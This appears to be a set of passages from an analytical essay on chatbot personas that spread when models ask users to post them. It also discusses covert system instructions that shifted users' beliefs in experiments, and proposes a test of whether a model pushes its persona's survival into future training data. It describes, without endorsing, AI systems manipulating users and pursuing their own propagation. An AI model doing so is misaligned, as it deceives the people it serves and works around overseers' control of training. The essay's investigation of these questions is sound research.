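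Selection could explain how some personas spread. Chatbots produce an enormous variety of text, and most of it stays in private conversations. A persona that happens to ask its user to post will be more visible online than one that doesn't, and other people may then copy it. A prompt could therefore spread without planning to, as a biological parasite does. *Persona Parasitology* takes this comparison further and considers what it would predict.

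One user described their own episode, which lasted from April to about late June 2025. The same short text brought the persona back in several companies' chatbots, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to drop it. Another commenter thought the user's description of their mental state matched a manic episode. The account is useful as a description of the experience, but it can't show its cause.

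These reports show that people posted such material and that some seeds work, but not that a model intended it. Lopez searched for cases that fitted a pattern, had no comparison group, and mostly saw public posts without the conversations behind them. Such posts often don't show whether the chatbot or the user first proposed spreading the persona. Lopez concludes that the behaviour is probably mostly emergent, and that the personas are typically not malicious.

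### Where the influence comes from

A slanted sentence looks the same whether someone told the model to slant it, the model picked up the slant in training, or the model was pursuing a goal. The evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

The evidence is strongest for influence that is deliberately built into a model. In randomised experiments on several political and social questions, a few lines of hidden instructions to the model changed what people wrote and what they said they believed. A company that builds a writing tool could add such instructions without its users seeing them. The experiments don't establish how long the effect lasts or how much of it passes to a second person.

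Experiments also support the idea that by-products of a model's training can influence people. GPT-4o suggested sushi to Indian writers without being told to, and the spread of "delve" among podcast hosts also seems to have been unplanned. Subliminal learning is a related effect between models. There is good evidence that these by-products change people's writing, but weaker evidence that they change people's opinions, because the experiments that measured opinions used deliberately slanted assistants.

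The persona reports are a reason to investigate whether models pursue influence as their own aim, but they don't show that any model has done so. A better test would pair fresh copies of a model with simulated users who never mention consciousness or personas, and record whether the model steers them towards posting on its behalf. Researchers could then tell some copies that public posts will enter the next model's training data, and tell others that they won't. A habit left over from training would probably produce similar requests in both cases. If the model pushed harder when posting would help its persona survive, and tried another approach when a user refused, a goal would become the more plausible explanation.
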